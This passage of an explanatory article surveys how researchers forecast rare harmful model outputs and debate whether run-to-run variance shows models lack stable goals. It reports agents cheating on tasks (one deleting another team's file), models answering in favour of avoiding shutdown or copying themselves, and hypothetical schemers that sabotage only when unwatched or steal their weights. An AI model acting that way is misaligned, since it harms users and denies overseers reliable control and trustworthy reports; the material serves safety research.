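The main test used 100,000 generated requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, it measured the probability that a model would reply with one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the token probabilities without sampling. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. From the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 requests, the method forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

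The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 requests were used to forecast 90,000. The misses could be very large, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

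A model can word the same instructions in many ways, so one specific sentence is a narrow target. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers therefore sampled at least 100 outputs per request and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

They also tested misaligned actions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Where no prompt in the test set had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the errors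 were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the simpler method. A model's answers on a written test may also differ from its actions as an agent.

### What the forecasts can miss

The method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same source. Even if they do, the test can miss a rare kind of request. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a kind that brings out the behavior half the time. A deployment with 90,000 requests would contain about nine of these, but a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case its highest scores would give no sign of the danger.

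This happens with real data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the method to eleven language models and real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

The same paper proposes training models so that their risk is easier to forecast. In two small tests, one on a language model built to be vulnerable to jailbreaks and one on a simulated grid with rare traps, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did, or more.

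Cost is another obstacle, because measuring an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 by plain sampling takes several hundred thousand outputs for a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number with importance sampling. The experimenters alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful outputs more often. They sample from that version and correct for the change by weighting each harmful output by

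weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The average weight, counting harmless outputs as zero, estimates the original model's elicitation probability. If half of the unsafe version's outputs are harmful, and each of these is 50,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.5 / 50,000, or one in 100,000. A few hundred samples may be enough. The estimate tends to be too low if the original model can fail in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

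### Cheating rates

Safety testers now publish rates of bad behavior for many models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios, and testers ran each variant of a scenario five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

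GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

An average cheating rate, like an average success rate, doesn't show whether a model's behavior varies between runs of the same scenario. Gemini 4 Neon would score 8% if it cheated on every run of 2 scenarios and never in the other 23, with no variation between runs. It would also score 8% if it had an 8% chance of cheating on each run of every scenario, and then about a third of the scenarios would give mixed results in five runs.

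The difference matters to someone who gives an agent the same task 100 times. If the cheating is concentrated in a few kinds of task, the agent will cheat either every time or never, and a few trial runs will show which. If every run carries an 8% risk, the trial runs may well show no cheating, but the agent is almost certain to cheat at least once in 100 runs. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes results for each of the 11 environments its scenarios take place in. These can show whether the cheating is concentrated in certain environments, but only counts for each repeated scenario can show whether it is concentrated in certain tasks or equally likely on every run.

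## Does variance across runs show that a model has no stable goal?

Variance across runs is weak evidence about a model's goals unless we know what causes it. Hägele and colleagues nevertheless end their paper by saying that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they expect them to fail in "inconsistent ways that do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal".

Much of the dispute over this claim comes from the word "coherence", which people use in at least four senses.

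| Sense of coherence | An agent has it if | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across runs | it makes the same errors on every run | Hägele and colleagues, in their measure of error-incoherence |
| Consistency within a run | it keeps to one aim from the start of a run to the end | Critics who worry about one agent carrying out a long plan |
| Fit to one utility function | a single ranking of outcomes explains its choices | Sohl-Dickstein, in defining coherence |
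| Parts that work together | its actions don't undo one another | Sohl-Dickstein, in the phrase "hot mess" |

An agent can be consistent across runs without being consistent within each run, and vice versa. Suppose an agent that has to tidy a folder moves all the files into a new subfolder and then moves them all back, on every run. Its runs agree, but its actions undo one another. Another agent might pick a different charity on each run and spend the whole run raising money for it, so its runs differ even though it pursues a single goal within each.

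The blog post by Hägele and colleagues illustrates incoherence with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, which leads to a meltdown. The AI loses its aim within a single run, but error-incoherence is measured across separate runs. If the AI got distracted at the same point every time, every run would end in a meltdown and all of the error would be bias.

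In a comment on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the team member who proposed the more exact name "cross-sample error-consistency" also listed two kinds of coherence that the study did not measure: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The second matters more for the dispute about goals, because an agent needs consistency within a run to carry out a long harmful plan.

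### What the survey asked

The evidence in Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay came from a survey of 14 people, one of whom had two roles. Four people listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The raters didn't know the hypothesis. In each of the four categories, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

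In the instructions, Sohl-Dickstein explained coherence with three questions: how well an entity's behavior fits an attempt to "optimize a single fixed utility function", how well it fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein did not mention repeated runs in any of them.

The three questions can have different answers. A commenter under RobertM's post points out that the first two bring to mind an agent that wants one well-defined thing, which makes a thermostat seem more coherent than Google. But Google can sell advertising, phones and cloud storage without these businesses working against each other. An entity may therefore rank low for coherence because it has many goals, rather than because it acts against them.

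The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings often differed greatly. Sohl-Dickstein suspects that they interpreted the question differently, and notes that people may find the aims of intelligent creatures harder to recognize. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look less so, because we understand fewer of its actions. The survey is evidence about how scientists see these entities, and it doesn't show whether a language model's runs share a goal.

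A less coherent model is not necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An entity with a capability of 100 that applies 80% of it would then have an effectiveness of 80, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies 30% would have an effectiveness of 300.

A reply in the LessWrong thread on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that the essay needs an extra premise, that an agent can harm another only if it is the more coherent of the two. That premise is false. A commenter under RobertM's post observes that a nematode may be more coherent than a human, but orcas would be much safer living next to nematodes than next to humans. The reply is a little unfair to the essay, which allows that effectiveness may rise while coherence falls. But the reply does refute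 the inference that a less coherent agent is less able to do harm.

### A fixed goal with random choices

Consider an agent that values outcome A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and chooses each available option i with probability

P(i) = exp(U_i / T) / Σ_j exp(U_j / T)

This is the softmax formula with utilities in place of logits. The sum covers only the available options, and T sets how random the choice is. At T = 1, the agent picks A over B 73% of the time. It picks B, which it values less, the other 27% of the time, even though its utilities never change.

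Compare it with an agent that makes the same choices except between A and C:

| Choice | Agent with utilities 2, 1, 0 | Agent with cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 73% |
| B over C | 73% | 73% |
| A over C | 88% | 27% |

The second agent usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can rank the options this way. The agent would often pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, leaving it with A again but three fees poorer. Yet the average entropy of its choices is 0.58 nats, close to the first agent's 0.51, so a measure of randomness hardly distinguishes the two.

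The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule of this kind in 1959. Each option has a fixed strength, here exp(U/T), and its chance of being chosen is its share of the total strength. The odds therefore multiply. If they are 2.72 to 1 for A over B and the same for B over C, they must be 7.39 to 1 for A over C, which is the 88% in the table. The cyclic agent's odds for A over C are only 0.37 to 1, so it violates Luce's rule.

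In an older theory, which Louis Thurstone published in 1927, the valuations themselves fluctuate. Each time the agent compares two outcomes x and y, it draws a utility for each from a bell curve with a fixed mean μ and standard deviation σ, and picks the higher one. The chance of picking x is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If all the bell curves are equally wide and the first two choices are again 73%, this predicts 89% for A over C. The two theories are hard to tell apart in practice, and both rule out the cyclic agent.

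Testing either theory requires choices from several different sets of options. Any list of nonzero probabilities for one question fits the exponential rule exactly if we define each utility as T ln p. Thirty answers to one question therefore can't establish a fixed utility function or rule one out. Error-incoherence can't either, because it comes from repeated answers to single questions.

Randomness can also be part of pursuing a goal well. An agent that values two tickets equally loses nothing by picking one at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the only strategy that an opponent can't exploit is to pick each move at random with equal probability. A commenter under RobertM's post objects that such a player would look very incoherent when measured by error-incoherence, however well it plays. This objection applies to games and creative work, where variety is useful, but much less to the exam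 questions and software repairs in the experiments, where a wrong answer has no strategic value.

### Temperature can reorder answers

For a single token choice, the sampling temperature changes the candidates' probabilities but not their ranking, because it divides every logit by the same positive number.

When a model reasons before answering, many chains of thought can lead to the same answer, and the probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of those chains. Suppose a model can start its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at temperature 1. The first start always leads to answer X, and the other two always lead to answer Y.

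| Temperature | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 39% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

The first opening is the most likely at every temperature, but the most likely answer switches from Y to X as the temperature changes. Similarly, in the case of the actress born in 1972, GPT-3.5's greedy answer differed from the one that sampling favored at the start.

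The T in a model of an agent's choices therefore differs from the sampler's temperature setting. If a language model prefers Y at temperature 1 and X at 0.25, its preference depends on both the model and the sampler. Researchers have to test more than one temperature before treating a preference ranking as a fixed property of the model.

### What if each run has its own goal?

A fixed goal can coexist with randomness, but that doesn't show that language models have one. A model might pursue different goals in different runs. A harmful project would then be harder to sustain, because the next instance would probably not continue what the last one began.

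One commenter under RobertM's post gives the best version of this argument. If a system became very good at achieving goals in general but learned the wrong one, it would have no reason to act at random, so it should fail in the same way every time. Researchers have seen this in a simple video game, where an agent meant to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not competently pursuing one wrong goal. The commenter calls the evidence in the paper "extremely weak", but thinks its direction is clear.

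The same commenter considers a system that picks a goal at random and then pursues it competently. Such a system seems unstable, because pursuing a goal well takes a lot of information about that goal. If the system loses that information overnight, it may pick another goal the next day and end up achieving nothing.

That depends on whether anything carries the goal from one session to the next. Suppose a harmful project takes ten sessions, and a model has a 20% chance of adopting the harmful aim each time it starts afresh. If every session starts afresh, the chance that all ten are harmful is 0.2^10, about one in ten million. But if the first session writes its plan into a file and the later sessions follow it, the chance is 20%. A test that runs only first sessions would measure the same variance in both cases.

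A single run may be long enough to do serious harm. Runs with different final goals can also share an intermediate step. Sohl-Dickstein notes in his essay that some such steps, like gaining power, help with many different goals. If five agents with different aims all start by copying the same passwords, the theft occurs in every run even though the final outcomes vary. The variance an experimenter finds therefore depends on which outcome the experiment records.

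Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that models will have stable goals. They argue that a language model is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next, and that very few such systems optimize a fixed objective. RobertM answers with a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 points out that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed in the discussion, replying that any useful property takes hard work to train. The dispute is over whether training makes a model competent before it gives the model the right goal, and the rarity of optimizers doesn't settle that.

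### A tiny bias and a larger variance

RobertM tests the link between variance and goals with the example of a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. If we read the second number as the squared bias, these are the values for a pass/fail task that the model fails once in 1,000 runs. Error-incoherence on such a task equals the pass rate, so it is 0.999 whatever causes the failures. A model that mistypes a file name once in 1,000 runs therefore gets the same score as one that carefully steals its own weights once in 1,000 runs, even though the second model's harmful runs could be very consistent from start to finish.

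Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position. If such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, the goal would probably differ between instances and change over time. He made an exception for models trained directly toward a harmful goal.

The claim that a model's goals vary between runs is partly right, because 999 of the 1,000 instances would not join in the bad behavior. But the numbers don't show that the rare bad runs have different goals from each other. If a model fails in one run out of 1,000, and always by stealing its weights, its bad runs share a single goal. The claim that goals change over time has even less support, because the experiments compared the results of separate runs and did not track an agent's goal within a run.

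RobertM also worries about deceptive schemers, models that behave well in tests because they plan to pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer's failures count as bias, since it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. That is true if the test includes the situations where the schemer acts. Suppose it sabotages work only when nobody is watching, and every test is supervised. Then the only errors in the test data are its ordinary mistakes, which may well vary from run to run, so its error-incoherence may be high.

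Hägele and colleagues still consider harmful goals an open problem. They divide bias into two parts: the model's average departure from its training objective, and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. They worry that the second part will dominate when designers specify objectives badly, because the first part and the variance should both shrink as models improve. A capable agent could then exploit a flaw in its scoring on every run, which would amount to a stable, unwanted goal. They therefore recommend more research on such flaws, and their position is less reassuring than the sentence about stable goals suggests.

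### Changing answers about being disconnected

In the paper's most striking example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between A and B on almost every sample when answering a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues say they chose this question because it had one of the highest variances in the set, so it does not show how often models' answers vary this much.

At least three explanations fit the example, and of these only the third resembles a change of goal. First, the model may value the two options almost equally, in which case the exponential rule predicts answers close to 50/50. Second, it may have reasons on both sides and reach a different verdict depending on which reasons it writes down first. Third, it may adopt different characters in different samples, one that accepts disconnection and one that resists it.

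More samples of the same question can't show whether the model is nearly indifferent to disconnection or whether some samples adopt a character that resists it. Experimenters could instead change the consequences of disconnection. If the model is nearly indifferent, a small change should shift almost all its answers the same way. If some samples do adopt a character that resists disconnection, those samples should also resist in related questions. Both tests would measure only written answers, and an agent with access to the off switch might act differently.

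### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether one utility function fits choices from many separate samples. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results into a probability. They fitted Thurstone's model, with a mean and a variance for each outcome, and checked how well the fitted model predicted each language model's usual choice.

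As models grew larger, the fit improved, preferences became stronger, and cycles became rarer. In the largest, the chance that three sampled choices formed a cycle fell below 1%. That chance would be 25% if every choice were a coin flip, or if each sample drew a new random ranking of the outcomes, because every comparison would then be 50/50 across samples. This is good evidence against the idea that large models' stated preferences change completely from run to run.

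The drop in cycles in larger models is weaker evidence that growth makes the underlying ranking more orderly. The agent with utilities 2, 1 and 0 produces cycles 13% of the time only because its choices are noisy. Tripling its utilities to 6, 3 and 0 leaves the ranking unchanged but cuts cycles to 0.4%. Larger models could therefore produce fewer cycles because their choices are less random, even if their rankings are no more orderly.

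The direction of the cycles would help to distinguish an agent that follows Luce's rule from the cyclic agent. An agent that follows Luce's rule is equally likely to produce a cycle in one direction (A over B, B over C, C over A) as in the other. The cyclic agent produces cycles 41% of the time, and 20 times as often in one direction as in the other.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That rate is compatible with a fixed utility function, since the agent with utilities 2, 1 and 0 picks its favorite from all three options 67% of the time. But other factors could also influence the answers, so the result doesn't show that the fitted utilities cause the choices.

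Averaging over both orders of the options can also hide a position bias. A model that always picks the first option scores 50/50, the same as one that chooses at random. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92% of the time. If a prompt were repeated with the options in only one order, such a model would appear to strongly prefer one of them.

### When the wording changes the choice

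Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the values models express depend heavily on the format of the question. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions, and varied the format by reversing the order of the answer scale or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human surveys.

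In another test, models judged pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating made the largest difference, especially for letters that contrasted long-term and short-term thinking.

Despite the paper's title, little of this variation comes from sampling, since the main tests used temperature zero and averaged three repetitions. The differences come from the prompt, and they are stronger evidence against a fixed utility function than random variation would be. An agent that cares only about outcomes may choose at random between two of them, but its choice shouldn't depend systematically on which end of the scale comes first.

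Khan and colleagues also challenged a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan's team asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries, this time at temperature 1. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

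They conclude that such preferences are largely a product of how researchers ask the question. Their result is consistent with a model that values the lives equally and breaks ties by some irrelevant feature when forced to choose. But post-training may also have taught GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal without changing how it trades them off. Asking it to choose between unequal numbers of lives, with a neutral answer available, would distinguish the two explanations. A model that values lives equally should prefer saving nine Americans to saving one Japanese person, while a model with the reported exchange rate should prefer saving the one Japanese person.

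The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of wording, but both can be right. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they changed the language, phrasing or option labels. A correlation across 500 very different outcomes mostly reflects large gaps, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid, and doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount. Khan and colleagues measured changes in the answers themselves, on questions where reasonable people disagree. Large models may therefore rank very different outcomes consistently but have no fixed order for those they value similarly.

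Didenko and colleagues (2026) found that models' rankings on two value scales hardly changed with temperature. They also reviewed how reliable such tests are. In one analysis they cite, going from 1 sample to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, so most of the unreliability evidently came from something other than sampling. Another study they cite, by Trhlik and colleagues (2026), compared nine models' emotions and personality traits across five settings. Agreement between the rankings across settings averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ranged from 0.36 to 0.90 depending on the trait.

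Stated values may also be a poor guide to behavior. Didenko and colleagues report correlations below 0.3 between the values that models expressed and what they did in a donation task. For 14 models in another study, answers to a values questionnaire had a median rank correlation of 0.04 with the same models' free-text responses to concrete situations. A model could therefore give very consistent survey answers from which we could learn almost nothing about its goals as an agent.

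### Measuring goals from actions

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues infer goals from actions instead of statements. They measure how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their prediction uses the exponential rule, with the amount of randomness chosen to best fit the agent.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting rule gives that direction a probability of 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's actual moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. The 80% mouse has a goal on this measure even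 though its runs differ, because goal-directedness is a matter of degree.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure shows how unlikely the behavior is to be accidental, not whether the mouse wants cheese. If half the runs always seek cheese and half always avoid it, the combined score is zero, the same as for a mouse with no interest in cheese. A score of zero across many runs can therefore come from strong but opposite goals.

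Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and its behavior looks the same in all three cases. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random movement then looks the same as a determined effort to reach it.

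Whether an agent's goal is stable depends on how we describe the goal. Suppose an agent chooses cheese or nuts at the start of each run and then pursues that food. We can say that its goal changes between runs, or that it has one constant goal, to get whichever food it chose at the start of the run. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This undermines general claims that a system has or lacks "any stable goal". But we can still test a specific claim, such as that an agent pursues the user's goal on every run.

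### Separating noise from a change of goal

The most useful data would be several related decisions from the same run. Suppose an agent chooses between cheese and nuts ten times per run, and across all runs it chooses cheese half the time. If each run has its own goal, the first five choices in a run predict the last five almost perfectly, whereas they don't help to predict them if the variance is noise around one goal.

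One problem is that a language model reads its own earlier choices and may repeat them. Experimenters can reduce this by stopping a run before the choice of interest and sampling two separate continuations. Suppose that at the stopping point, the agent has a 90% chance of picking cheese in half the runs and a 10% chance in the other half. Two continuations of the same run will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while two unrelated runs will agree 50% of the time. If all the variation comes from noise after the stopping point, both figures will be 50%.

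Agreement between continuations doesn't prove that the run has a goal of its own. The agent may have made a factual mistake early on, like a model that writes the wrong year and then names the wrong head of state. Changing the situation can separate these cases:

| Change to the situation | Noise around one goal | Early factual mistake | Different goal on this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample two continuations | They agree no more than separate runs do | They agree more often | They agree more often |
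| Correct the false belief | No change | The agent returns to its usual goal | No change |
| Raise the cost of missing the usual goal | Deviations become rarer | Deviations may continue | Deviations continue |
| Block the agent's route | It looks for another way to its usual goal | It looks for another way, still misinformed | It looks for another way to the unusual goal |

The third row follows from the exponential rule. At T = 1, an agent picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if their utilities differ by 1, but only 0.7% of the time if they differ by 5. Noise around a fixed goal should therefore shrink as the stakes rise. If an agent keeps choosing against its supposed goal when the stakes are very high, it probably has a different goal or doesn't understand the situation.

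Lack of skill can also look like lack of purpose. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that measures an agent's abilities in controlled settings, works out the best it could do with those abilities, and compares this with what it actually does. An agent may not be trying if it fails at a step it can usually perform, but we can't infer anything about its motives from failure at a step it never manages.

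For rare failures, experimenters also need to collect the failed runs and compare them with each other. If a model fails in 1,000 of a million runs, the overall variance would be the same whether those failures were 1,000 unrelated blunders or the same theft each time. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can measure little about hidden goals, because it needs a well-defined target such as a correct answer or a unit test. To look for a schemer, experimenters would have to vary the conditions that might trigger its hidden goal, such as whether the agent believes anyone is watching.
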